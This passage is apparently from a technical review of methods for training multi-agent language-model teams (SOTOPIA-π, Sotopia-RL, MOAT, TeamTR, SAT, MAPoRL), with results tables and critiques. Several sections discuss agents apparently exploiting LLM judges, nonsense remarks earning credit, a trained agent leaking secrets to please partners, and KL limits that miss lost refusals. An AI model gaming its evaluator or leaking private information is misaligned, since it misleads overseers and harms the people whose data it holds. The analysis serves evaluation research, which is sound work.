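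A judge then scores each character on seven dimensions. The main one is goal completion, scored from 0 to 10. The others are believability, knowledge gained, the effect on the relationship, material benefit, keeping secrets and following social rules. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with people's on 200 episodes and found GPT-4 a reasonable substitute on some dimensions, especially goal completion. However, the models in those episodes had not been trained on GPT-4's ratings.

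The conversations in SOTOPIA-π are not quite teamwork, since the agents' goals often conflict and there is no team reward. A full evaluation also needs a comparison with a single agent working alone, which is impossible here because an agent can't haggle by itself.

### Generating, filtering and training

The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 writes new tasks from short prompts about everyday life. For example, it turned "travel without food" into a task about two friends on a remote road trip, one of whom wants to keep going while the other wants to turn back. Nobody checked these tasks by hand. Each round of training used 100 tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task. None of the tasks overlapped with the test tasks.

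The second step is to collect and filter conversations. In behaviour cloning (BC), two copies of GPT-4 play the characters, and the smaller model learns to copy them. In self-reinforcement (SR), the model being trained plays both characters and learns from its own best conversations. In both methods, GPT-4 rates how far each character achieved its goal. For SR, Wang and colleagues kept the top 20% of conversations on each task. For BC, they kept each character's two best conversations on every task, plus any others in which both characters scored above a threshold. Ranking within each task stops easy tasks from supplying most of the data.

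Third, they fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B. Each turn became one training example. The input was the information visible to the character and the conversation so far, and the output was the character's next action in JSON. They used QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model.

Both BC and SR are forms of SFT. SR resembles RL in that the model learns from its own rewarded behaviour, but the model generates the conversations once and then trains on that fixed set for several passes. The best version, BC+SR, trained with BC first and then on new conversations it had generated itself.

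### Why the judge and people disagreed

In the tests, each model talked to GPT-3.5, a partner it had not trained with. The table's scores for the hard scenarios cover the same 28 conversations per model, drawn from the 14 scenarios that Zhou and colleagues found most difficult.

| Model | Goal, all scenarios (GPT-4's rating) | Goal, hard scenarios (GPT-4's rating) | Goal, hard scenarios (people's rating) | MMLU |
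|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.07 | 3.25 | 2.89 | 49.21 |
| SR | 5.83 | 3.96 | 3.32 | 43.46 |
| BC | 7.27 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 47.48 |
| BC+SR | 7.62 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 48.57 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.25 | not tested |

In GPT-4's ratings, the small model matched GPT-4 across all scenarios and came close on the hard ones. Human raters gave BC+SR 4.29 on the hard scenarios, while GPT-4 gave it 5.71. The gain over the original model was also smaller in the human ratings, at 1.40 points compared with 2.46 in GPT-4's. The human-rated gain just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), although people did find the trained model significantly more believable and better at preserving relationships.

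The gap between the two sets of ratings grew from 0.36 points for the original model to 1.42 for BC+SR. Some widening is expected when the training data is selected using a judge's ratings. Suppose each rating is the conversation's real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 and the error has one of 1, the error accounts on average for 1² / (2² + 1²), or a fifth, of the amount by which a rating is above average. A conversation rated 2.5 points above average is then typically 2 points better and 0.5 points overrated, so choosing the top-rated conversations favors overrated ones as well as good ones.

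Random errors in GPT-4's ratings would do little lasting harm, because they aren't tied to any feature of the text that the model could learn to reproduce. Systematic errors are worse. If GPT-4 tends to overrate, for example, warm announcements that a deal is close, the selected conversations will contain more of them, and the model will learn to make them whether or not there is a deal. GPT-4 then grades the finished model and overrates it for the same reason. Consistent with this, the correlation between GPT-4's goal ratings and people's fell from 0.76 for the original model to 0.58 for BC+SR.

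Selection may not fully explain the wider gap, though. Most of the widening came from BC, which brought the gap to 1.27, and adding SR afterwards contributed only another 0.15. A simple preference by GPT-4 for its own style doesn't explain it either, since the gap for GPT-4's own conversations was only 0.64. A small model may pick up GPT-4's manner more easily than its negotiating skill, and a judge that gives credit for manner would then overrate the small model more than GPT-4. This is only a guess, since there were just 28 conversations per model.

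People also rated the GPT-3.5 partner, and those ratings matter more for teamwork. The partner's goal score rose from 2.98 with the original Mistral-7B to 5.55 with BC+SR, a larger gain than the trained model's own. The pair's combined score rose from 5.87 to 9.84, above the 8.89 for GPT-4 paired with the same partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two sides were reaching agreement more often. The trained model may also have been giving too much away, which would be a much less serious fault in a teammate than in a negotiator.

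### What happened to general knowledge

BC+SR scored 0.64 points lower on MMLU than the original model. If the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find so little forgetting and suggested that social ability might be independent of the ability to answer questions.

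The SR result makes that hard to accept as it stands. Training with SR alone lowered the MMLU score by 5.75 points, far more than chance would explain, and produced the smallest social gain. BC improved performance on the social tasks almost three times as much and lowered MMLU by only 1.73 points. The loss of knowledge was evidently not proportional to the gain in social skill, which is some evidence that the two are independent. But independent abilities can still share weights, and training one can damage the other.

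SR lowered the MMLU score when it started from the original model but raised it by 1.09 points when it started from the BC model. The quality of the conversations may explain the difference. The original Mistral-7B conversed poorly, so even the top 20% of its conversations may not have been good. The large loss also fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT on a fixed set of a model's own correct answers can cause severe forgetting. However, that finding doesn't explain why SR didn't lower the score after BC, and SOTOPIA-π reports only one MMLU score for each method.

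Some of the drop in SR's score may come from malformed answers rather than lost knowledge. When a model's answer was malformed, the scoring took the first option letter in it or, if there was none, picked an option at random, which is right a quarter of the time. If SR had kept the model's knowledge intact but made it give no option letter on an extra 24% of questions, its score would have fallen from 49.21 to about 43.4, almost exactly its actual score. Training only on JSON actions could plausibly have this effect, although BC used the same format and did much less harm. Publishing the rate of malformed answers would settle the question. An instruction-following test such as IFEval would also have helped, since being unable to answer in the requested form is an important loss even if the model still knows the facts.

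### One safety scenario

The safety test used a single scenario. One character wants to injure a third person, and the other wants to express dislike of that person but prevent violence. Each model played each role nine times, and the researchers labelled the results by hand.

In the violent role, the original model expressed an intention to injure in all nine conversations, while the model trained with BC+SR did so in four, the same as GPT-4. BC+SR also reduced the average number of toxic words from 3.6 to 0.9. SR alone raised the average to 5.5 and BC alone raised it to 7.5, and both of those models still expressed the intention every time. However, the original model often dropped out early, which gave it less time to use offensive language.

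Nine conversations are weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the method improves safety. Four out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because all nine share one plot. The model was also told to play someone violent, so the test measures how it handles a role, not whether it would refuse a dangerous request from a real user. At most, the results suggest that the order and combination of training stages can affect harmful language as well as knowledge.

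### Later work: Sotopia-RL and its successors

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaced filtering with RL and tried to work out how much each remark contributed to a conversation's score. GPT-4o reads each finished conversation and gives every remark a contribution score between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the overall score. In a conversation rated 9 for goal completion, a remark with a contribution of 0.5 gets 4.5. The same process gives each remark scores for the relationship and the knowledge gained, and the reward is the average of the three scores after rescaling. A second model learns to predict this reward from the conversation so far, and GRPO then trains the agent one reply at a time.

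The trained Qwen2.5-7B model did better on the hard scenarios when GPT-4o could see how each conversation ended before labelling its remarks. It scored 7.81 for goal completion, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each remark without seeing what came after it. The second score was slightly below the 6.76 for BC alone.

People again saw less improvement than the judge did:

| Training | Goal (GPT-4o's rating) | Goal (people's rating) | Correlation |
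|---|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but people's by only 0.09. This is consistent with the rising correlation, because correlation measures whether two judges rank conversations alike. If GPT-4o rated every conversation exactly two points higher than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. People rated only 28 conversations per model, and GPT-4o's averages appear to come from a larger set, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

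Yu and colleagues argue that their model did not exploit the judge, since the gains held with five judges and five partners. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of GPT-4o explains the gains, but all five judges were language models and may share a bias, for example toward longer remarks. The trained agent averaged 77 words per remark, compared with 36 for the *SOTOPIA-π* method.

The training also made the agent worse at keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Its score across all scenarios fell from −0.09 after BC to −0.61, where 0 means nothing leaked. Other weightings of the three rewards gave even lower scores, down to −1.31. The agent's average over the seven dimensions still went up, even though an agent that reveals private information to please its partner would be a liability in a team that handles customer data.

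More recent projects train on whole conversations. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every character, with GPT-5 scoring the outcome. Without safeguards the training failed, because nonsensical remarks earned credit whenever the conversation ended well. Their remedies included having GPT-5 check each remark and stopping the training early. They used GPT-5-Chat, which is closely related to the training judge, for all their evaluations.

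*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn for six qualities, in addition to rewarding the final result. The paper also retests the *Sotopia-RL* method on its own version of the tasks. *Sotopia-RL* raised goal success from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's 42.3% to 48.6% but lowered the relationship score from 0.31 to 0.26. *SocialRL* improved both, to 52.3% and 0.36, though its agents still sometimes compromise too much. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) keeps the final judge's scores out of the training reward, which is a sensible precaution against the judge problem.

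General abilities got less attention. Yu and colleagues tested toxicity and moral judgement and found no deterioration, but they compared their model with the BC version, so the test would miss any damage done by BC. The main experiments in *One Model, All Roles* and *SocialRL* cover only social behaviour and games.

Two related projects did test for forgetting. *DEMO* (2024) used SFT to teach two models to analyse and continue dialogues as GPT-4o would. Both improved slightly on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, while MMLU fell by 0.67 points for one and rose by 0.12 for the other. *DEMO* also reports stable scores on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers. However, all the scores were between 45% and 47% on two-option questions, where guessing would get 50%, so they are weak evidence about whether good behaviour survived.

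*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used RL to make Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic towards simulated users, which raised its score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2. The paper also tested mathematics, coding and instruction following (IFEval), but its headline claim is only that mathematics and coding abilities were largely preserved.

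## Tuning team members in turn: MOAT and TeamTR

The simplest way to train a planner and a tool user is to fine-tune each one separately on its own examples, but both can improve and still work badly together. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Capability Gap*, give an example from GSM8K, which asks how many flats are empty in a building with 15 floors, 8 flats per floor and three-quarters of the flats occupied. A separately trained planner asked for the total number of flats, then asked twice for the number of empty ones. The tool user correctly found the total, 120, but for the next step it took three-quarters of that, which is the number of occupied flats. It then doubled the result for the redundant last step and answered 180. After joint training, the planner asked for the number of occupied flats and then a subtraction, and the tool user got the right answer, 30.

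*CMAT* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024), an early project of this kind, trained small models with a checker. It fine-tuned an assistant on example tasks, then updated the assistant's weights using the checker's feedback on its actions. On AgentBench, a set of agent tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 for database work, compared with 2.7 for the CodeLlama model it started from and 15.7 for GPT-3.5. But it trailed GPT-3.5 on four of the six tasks. The comparison with CodeLlama combines the effects of fine-tuning and feedback, so it doesn't show how much the checker contributed.

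### How MOAT trains the pair

Zhu and colleagues call their method MOAT, for multi-agent joint alignment tuning. Both agents begin with SFT, using the ordinary SFT loss, on data from Lumos, an earlier system that trains the two roles separately. The planner learns to write the example subgoals s for a task x, and the tool user learns to write the example tool calls a, given the task, the list of tools I and the subgoals.

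After that, MOAT alternates between the two agents. To train the planner, it samples 15 plans for each task. The tool user doesn't carry them out. Instead, the program calculates how likely the tool user would be to write the correct calls, which come from the training data, after reading each plan. The measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/|a|) Σ log P(a_i | a_<i, x, I, s))

If the tool user gives each token of the correct calls a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. At one quarter it is 4, so lower is better. The plan with the lowest perplexity becomes the preferred example s_w, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected example s_l. Pairs that differ by less than 0.1 are too close to be useful, and the program drops them. The planner then trains on the rest with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for learning from pairs of better and worse outputs:

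L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(s_w | x) / π_ref(s_w | x)] − β log[π(s_l | x) / π_ref(s_l | x)])

Here π is the planner, π_ref is a copy of it from before the step, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the planner. The loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69, and falls as the planner becomes more likely to produce the preferred plan and less likely to produce the rejected one.

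This takes little compute because no tools have to run, but it favours plans that lead to the reference calls. In the building example, a planner could ask for one quarter of 120. If the reference solution instead finds the occupied flats and subtracts them, the shorter plan would make the reference calls less likely and could become the rejected example.

The tool user then trains on the same 15 plans per task, both good and bad. It writes tool calls for each plan, and a critic (a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family) compares them with the reference solution and corrects those that fail. The tool user then undergoes SFT on the accepted and corrected calls. This gives it practice with the plans the planner actually produces, including flawed ones, whereas the original data contains only tidy subgoals. Zhu and colleagues mix in an equal amount of the initial data to limit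 forgetting. Their main experiments ran this cycle twice, and a third round added little.

### What MOAT gained

The fairest baseline is Lumos, which has the same two roles and tools but no joint training. The teams in the table trained on GSM8K, Mind2Web (web navigation) and StrategyQA (questions that need several facts). The other three tasks were new to them: SVAMP (arithmetic problems), WebShop (online shopping) and HotpotQA (questions that need several documents).

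| Starting model | Method | GSM8K | Mind2Web | StrategyQA | SVAMP | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Lumos | 46.6 | 29.9 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | MOAT | 47.4 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Lumos | 46.4 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 61.9 | 58.7 | 27.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MOAT | 48.2 | 34.7 | 56.0 | 73.7 | 59.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Lumos | 81.7 | 31.8 | 49.3 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 27.0 |
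| Qwen2.5-14B | MOAT | 82.4 | 32.6 | 55.3 | 87.4 | 65.8 | 28.0 |

MOAT won all 18 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but most of the gains are small. The headline gains of 3.1 points on familiar tasks and 4.4 on new ones are the averages for Mistral. About 90% of the 4.4-point gain comes from SVAMP, whose problems resemble those in GSM8K, while the gain on HotpotQA is one question out of 100. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so the teams improved from roughly chance level to slightly above it.

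Zhu and colleagues also compared MOAT with single Llama-2-7B models trained by the *AgentTuning* and *Agent-FLAN* methods. The single models averaged 35.0 and 35.7 on the new tasks, while MOAT averaged 52.3. But Lumos reached 49.6, so joint training accounts for only a small part of that gap.

Nearly all the benefit seems to come from training the planner. With Llama-2-7B, the full method averaged 46.8 on the two web tasks. Leaving out the tool user's training step lowered the average by 0.6 points, while leaving out the planner's lowered it by 2.6, back to the level of Lumos. Keeping the tool user's step but removing the critic gave 45.8, which is worse than skipping the step, evidently because the tool user's uncorrected attempts were poor training data.

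In another test on WebShop, Zhu and colleagues trained both systems for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). Lumos no longer improved reliably and sometimes got worse, while MOAT kept improving, so extra training time is unlikely to explain the gain. Better data may still have helped, since MOAT also had fresh plans and corrections from a much larger model.

### What the improvement guarantee assumes

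Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that MOAT never lowers the team's expected reward, as long as training either the planner or the tool user doesn't lower it while the other stays fixed. Because the expected reward also has an upper limit, it must converge to some value.

That reasoning is valid, but its premises are strong. The proof treats lower perplexity as equivalent to higher reward because the two are correlated, but a correlation doesn't guarantee that reward rises whenever perplexity falls. A planner could lower its average perplexity by improving its plans for tasks the team already solves while worsening its plans for a few others. In the Mistral experiments, perplexity on question answering fell only from 1.41 to 1.40, while the StrategyQA score rose by 6.7 points, so perplexity doesn't account for much of that gain.

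The proof also assumes that every round of training achieves its aim, which DPO on a limited sample doesn't guarantee. When Zhu and colleagues sampled five plans per task instead of 15, performance dropped on GSM8K and Mind2Web, perhaps because none of the five was good. Even if all the assumptions held, the reward could settle far below the best the team could achieve.

MOAT samples plans, updates the planner, and then trains the tool user on the plans sampled before the update. By then the planner writes slightly different plans, so the proof also assumes that the tool user's progress on the old plans carries over to the new ones.

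### Why cached trajectories go stale

With two agents this mismatch is probably small, but it grows with the size of the team. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies it in teams whose members take turns adding messages to a shared text. Each training stage updates every member once. To save computing, a developer might record trajectories at the start of the stage and use them for every update. But once the first agent has changed, its teammates will read messages that aren't in the recordings. The last agent to train learns from recordings of teammates that have all since been updated.

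The penalty for this follows from simple counting. If each update changes an agent's messages by a KL divergence of at most δ, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any particular kind of message changes by at most √(δ/2) on average, or about 7 percentage points for δ = 0.01. The contexts the team encounters then shift by at most a constant times √δ, which we can call one unit.

Before the i-th update, i − 1 teammates have already changed, so the recordings may be off by up to i − 1 units. Over a team of n agents this adds up to

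0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

units, which grows with the square of the team's size. Recording new trajectories after every update removes this sum entirely. Each update still costs one unit of its own, because changing an agent alters the contexts that follow its messages. The total penalty is therefore n units with fresh trajectories and n(n + 1)/2 with cached ones.

Xie and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with teams of 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Both methods had the same trajectory budget per stage.

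| Team size | Penalty, fresh | Penalty, cached | Accuracy, fresh (%) | Accuracy, cached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 83.5 | 82.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 85.2 | 79.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 86.8 | 71.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 87.9 | 58.7 |

With cached trajectories, every added agent made the team worse. Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing an update's expected gain on old and new trajectories. They report that the mismatch grew with team size to the power 1.94 for cached data and 1.07 for fresh data, close to the predicted exponents of 2 and 1. Fresh data made larger teams viable but not obviously worthwhile, since going from two agents to eight added only 4.4 points.

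The full guarantee puts a lower limit on the improvement from one stage:

improvement ≥ Σ L_i − [√2 γ A_max / (1 − γ)²] Σ √δ_i − Σ ζ_i / (1 − γ)

L_i is the estimated gain from the i-th update, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, A_max is the largest possible advantage, and ζ_i is the error in the advantage estimates. The limit can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, A_max = 1 and δ = 0.01, the middle term subtracts 12.7 for each update, but no L_i can exceed 10, so the formula could never guarantee an improvement. Xie and colleagues accept that their practical version is a training diagnostic and not a literal guarantee. The formal result also covers only teams in which one agent acts at a time.

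### TeamTR's limit on each agent

TeamTR runs the partly updated team before each update, so every agent trains on contexts that its current teammates produce. It scores the attempts much as GRPO does, then updates one agent with a penalty on the KL divergence from that agent's previous version. The program strengthens the penalty or stops the update as the divergence approaches 0.01. This limit is tight because it applies to the sum over all tokens in a message, which allows an average of only 0.00001 per token in messages of 1,000 tokens.

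Fresh trajectories and the KL limit both improved TeamTR's results. With three 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the full method scored 88.1% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Using cached trajectories reduced this to 71.1%, and removing the KL limit reduced it to 68.3%. A limit ten times looser gave 75.1%, and one ten times tighter gave 82.5%, probably because the agents learned too slowly. The order in which the agents trained made little difference. Fresh trajectories used only about 11% more tokens than cached ones. TeamTR also did better than cached training on τ-bench, where agents serve customers using tools, succeeding 52.9% of the time compared with 45.6%.

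Xie and colleagues report an average advantage of 7.1% over single-agent and sequential baselines, but they don't show how they calculated it. On the nine tests in their main table, the 8-billion-parameter team averaged 7.0 points above a fine-tuned debate team with a judge. It averaged 22.2 points above a single model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but that model had only one team member's share of the training budget. Xie and colleagues promise comparisons with a single model as large as the whole team and with repeated sampling, but their appendix doesn't contain them. Developers would most want these comparisons, because the paper starts from the premise that teams often lose to best-of-N sampling from one strong model.

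### SAT and replacing a team member

*SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier method by the same lead author. It also trains agents in turn under a KL limit, without a controller to hand out subtasks or judge answers. Its theory covers agents that act simultaneously as well as those that take turns. Unlike TeamTR, SAT records trajectories once per stage and uses importance weights to correct for teammates' updates since then. If an updated teammate is now half as likely to write a recorded message, that message counts half as much.

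Importance weights become unreliable as more agents change. In the TeamTR experiments, by the time the last of three agents trained, 100 weighted trajectories carried about as much information as 18 fresh ones. For the last of five agents, they carried as much as 4 fresh ones, and one trajectory had a weight of 4,582. Using importance weights in place of fresh trajectories gave 74.5% on the AIME, only 3.4 points better than leaving the old data uncorrected. These experiments don't directly test SAT, which caps its weights at 1. The cap prevents extreme weights but biases the estimates.

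SAT's main contribution is a way to upgrade one agent without retraining the rest. The newcomer starts as a blend of itself and the agent it replaces:

π_new ∝ π_newcomer^(1/(1+λ)) · π_old^(λ/(1+λ))

A larger λ keeps the blend closer to the old agent. When λ is 1, if the new agent gives two possible words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the old agent gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the blend gives each word 0.5. Training continues from this blend.

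Replacing two of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents with 8-billion-parameter ones raised the average on three tests from 56.5 to 66.9, about the same as the 66.5 from training the same mixture from scratch. But replacing one agent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the average from 56.5 to 55.9. SAT's guarantee applies only to the lower limit on improvement, so the actual score can fall even when that limit rises.

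SAT reports some of its other results inconsistently. The text gives the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 team 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, but the main table gives that score to a Llama team and 86.3% to the Qwen3 team. The upgrade results match the text. If the text is right, the Qwen3 team scored below the version of Qwen3-32B that reasons at length (81.4%), and the headline claim of a 3.9% lead over Qwen3-32B looks wrong.

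TeamTR's scores for single models and debate teams are identical to those in *SAT*, which describes these baselines as starting from base models. TeamTR's own teams started from instruction-trained models. If both descriptions are accurate, part of TeamTR's lead comes from a better starting point. The comparison between fresh and cached trajectories doesn't depend on these baselines, so it is stronger evidence than the 7.1% figure.

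Xie and colleagues also tested replacing a model in a team trained with TeamTR. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 20 stages, then replaced the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with Qwen3-8B. Swapping it in directly lowered the AIME score by 18.3 points, and after 20 more stages the team had reached only 58.2%. Formatting caused most of the trouble. Giving every agent the same system prompt, turning off Qwen3-8B's separately marked reasoning and converting its tool calls to a common format raised the final score to 76.8%.

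The last 8.5 points came from a step the researchers call alignment. The new agent trained on the old agent's outputs in 500 of the team's contexts before joining, until its KL divergence from the old agent was within the limit. With this step, the immediate drop was 2.9 points and the final score was 85.3%. The theory covers only the updates after the replacement, and the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens.

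### What the KL limit leaves unprotected

TeamTR keeps each agent close to its previous version, but it measures closeness only in the contexts that the team visits, so it may not protect general abilities. If a team practises only mathematics and logic puzzles, its training includes no requests for malware or questions about medieval history, and the limit doesn't measure changes in how its members would respond to them.

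If training lowers an agent's chance of refusing a certain kind of dangerous request from 95% to 50%, the KL divergence on those requests is about 0.49. But if none of them appear in the team's trajectories, they add nothing to the average divergence. Even if they made up one context in a hundred, they would add only about 0.005, half of TeamTR's limit for a single update.

The limit also resets to the latest version of the agent at every update. Each update can shift the probability of a behaviour by about 7 percentage points, so after 15 updates the limit no longer rules out a complete reversal, even in the contexts it monitors. TeamTR's main runs lasted 40 stages. Limiting each step may still help in practice, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that models with a small KL on the new task tended to forget less. But they measured the distance from the original model to the finished one,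 which can keep growing under TeamTR.

In theory, SAT's limit is stricter because it applies to every possible context, including dangerous requests, but the program checks only sampled contexts and ignores a small share of the highest values. MOAT's mixing doesn't fill the gap either, because the initial data it mixes in consist of subgoals and tool calls, which help preserve planning and tool-use skills. *AgentTuning*, by contrast, mixed in ordinary conversations. Penalising divergence from the original model on a sample of everyday questions and dangerous requests would be a more direct safeguard.

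None of the experiments with MOAT, TeamTR or SAT tested general knowledge, instruction following or refusals before and after training. CMAT's main results cover agent tasks and code correction. The most useful agent to test would be the Qwen3-8B newcomer in TeamTR, which learned to reproduce the outputs of a model less than a fifth of its size. This is SFT on another model's text, the kind of training that did the most damage in *Retaining by Doing*. The team score of 85.3% doesn't measure whether the newcomer kept its other abilities.

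## Training models to discuss problems together: MAPoRL

MOAT and TeamTR train one team member at a time. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses RL to train all the members of a discussion together. Without such training, extra turns of discussion often leave the answers no better. Park and colleagues argue that models can imitate a discussion but have never had to learn how to benefit from one.

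The models discuss each problem for a fixed number of turns. Every model sees all the earlier answers, and a majority vote on the last turn's answers decides the result.

### The reward and the joint update

The reward comes from a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Park and colleagues trained it on right and wrong solutions to the same questions. It classified 91% of solutions correctly on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

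Each answer earns credit for its own score and for the scores of the answers that come after it. The reward for an answer on turn t is

R = [V(own answer) + Σ_{t′>t} γ^(t′−t) · (average V of all agents' answers on turn t′)] / Σ_{t′≥t} γ^(t′−t)

where V is the verifier's score and γ discounts later turns. With γ = 1, suppose an agent's second-turn answer scores 0.2, and the team's two answers on the third and last turn score 0.9 and 0.7. The reward is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5, so a poor answer still gets credit if the discussion ends well. As with any team reward, it gets this credit whether or not it helped. Park and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the agent's own later answers. Their training settings refer to that version, so it is unclear which one produced the main results.

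They trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL method older than GRPO. A second network predicts the reward, and an answer's advantage depends on how far it beats that prediction. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Raising a good token's probability by more than the fraction ε therefore gives no further gain, which discourages large changes. Each agent has a separate adapter for each turn, with less than 0.2% as many weights as the base model. All the adapters train on the same discussions, so each agent trains with partners that are also learning.

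### Three agents and three turns

The main experiment used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Park and colleagues trained two agents on 12,800 questions and tested three agents together over three turns. They trained the agents only on the second and third turns, and the original model gave the first answers.

Untrained models could write up to 600 tokens per answer, twice the trained models' limit, but the extra room didn't help. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 67.7% on the first turn, 68.8% on the second and 64.0% on the third. The trained models improved as the discussion went on, on both GSM8K and ANLI. Fewer of their answers stayed wrong from one turn to the next, and fewer went from right to wrong.

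Training models to imitate good discussions lowered their accuracy. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models and used the best 1,280 for SFT. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points to 57.8% on the second turn, and by 11.4 points to 52.5% on the third. SFT on a fixed set of the models' own successes also did harm in *Retaining by Doing*, but here it harmed performance on the task the models were trained on.

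### Bonuses for useful influence

Park and colleagues also tried four bonuses, each with an equal penalty for the opposite change. The table shows their effect in two-turn discussions. Each figure is the share of cases with the rewarded change minus the share with the opposite change, in percentage points.

| Bonus | Change it rewards | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | A model corrects its answer when the majority was right | +17.57 | +19.24 |
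| α₀ | A model corrects its answer when the majority was wrong | +6.81 | +6.78 |
| β₁ | The majority becomes right after the model gave a right answer | +1.51 | +1.61 |
| β₀ | The majority becomes right after the model gave a wrong answer | −2.27 | −1.99 |

α₁ had the clearest benefit, cutting the share of answers that went from right to wrong when the majority was right from 5.3% to 2.7%. Park and colleagues emphasise β₀, reporting a 17.2% improvement from rewarding wrong answers that contain something useful. But two columns in their results appear to have swapped labels. Recalculating from the underlying proportions shows that the 17.2% applies to cases in which the model's answer was right. When the answer was wrong, as β₀ was meant for, the majority still got worse more often than it got better, and the bonus reduced the gap by only 0.28 points. In three-turn discussions, the bonuses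 together added little.

### Collaboration or subject knowledge

A team could improve simply because its members got better at mathematics. To check for this, Park and colleagues had the trained models answer the questions without any discussion.

| Test | Original Phi-3 | Trained for turn 2 | Trained for turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.9 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| ANLI | 45.1 | 45.8 | 45.3 |

The differences are well within what chance could produce, since each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. This makes it unlikely that the gains come from newly learned subject knowledge. Most of the projects covered so far lack this useful control.

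It doesn't show that the models learned to weigh arguments, though. From the second turn on, the prompt includes the verifier's score for every earlier answer and describes the scores as "generally quite reliable". A model could therefore improve by copying the highest-scored answer without judging its reasoning. The solo test can't detect this copying because it provides no scores.

The paper doesn't test the obvious baseline of taking three first-turn answers and picking the one the verifier scores highest, without training or discussion. If each answer is right 60.9% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of the three is right 94% of the time. Real errors overlap a good deal, so the true figure is lower, but this method might still match a trained team. Hiding the verifier's scores from a trained team would also show how much the team relies on them.

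Discussion training can also improve solo skill. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that training on signals from debates raised the accuracy of both the group's final vote and individual agents' first answers. MAPoRL's flat solo scores may therefore partly reflect the decision to leave the first turn untrained.

### Other datasets and other partners

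Park and colleagues also tested teams on a dataset they had not trained on.

| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| ANLI → GSM8K | trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K → ANLI | untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| GSM8K → ANLI | trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

By the third turn, the trained teams led by 8.0 and 3.9 points. But a developer using an untrained team could stop after the second turn, which reduces the leads to 3.2 and 2.1 points. The 2.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. Something the teams learned on ANLI did seem to carry over to mathematics, but it may have been the habit of trusting high scores, which would be equally useful on both tests.

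The paper's case for training all the agents, and not just one, rests on a simple game. On each of two turns, a player either works alone, for a reward of 0.5, say, or contributes a partial idea, for 0.3. If both contribute on the first turn, each gets 1 on the second. Contributing then pays only if the partner contributes at least 40% of the time:

(0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A player that trains with a partner who contributes 30% of the time learns to work alone. According to the paper's proof, two players who learn together settle on contributing whenever this threshold is below one half. But in those cases a single learner would also contribute if its fixed partner did so at least half the time, so the short game doesn't show that joint training is necessary with a reasonably cooperative partner. In longer simulated games of 10 or 20 turns, joint learning produced much more collaboration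 than learning with partners who contributed 50% to 70% of the time. The players in these games were calculated strategies, not language models. Park and colleagues did not train one language model while keeping its partners fixed, so their claim that individual training is insufficient is largely untested for language models.

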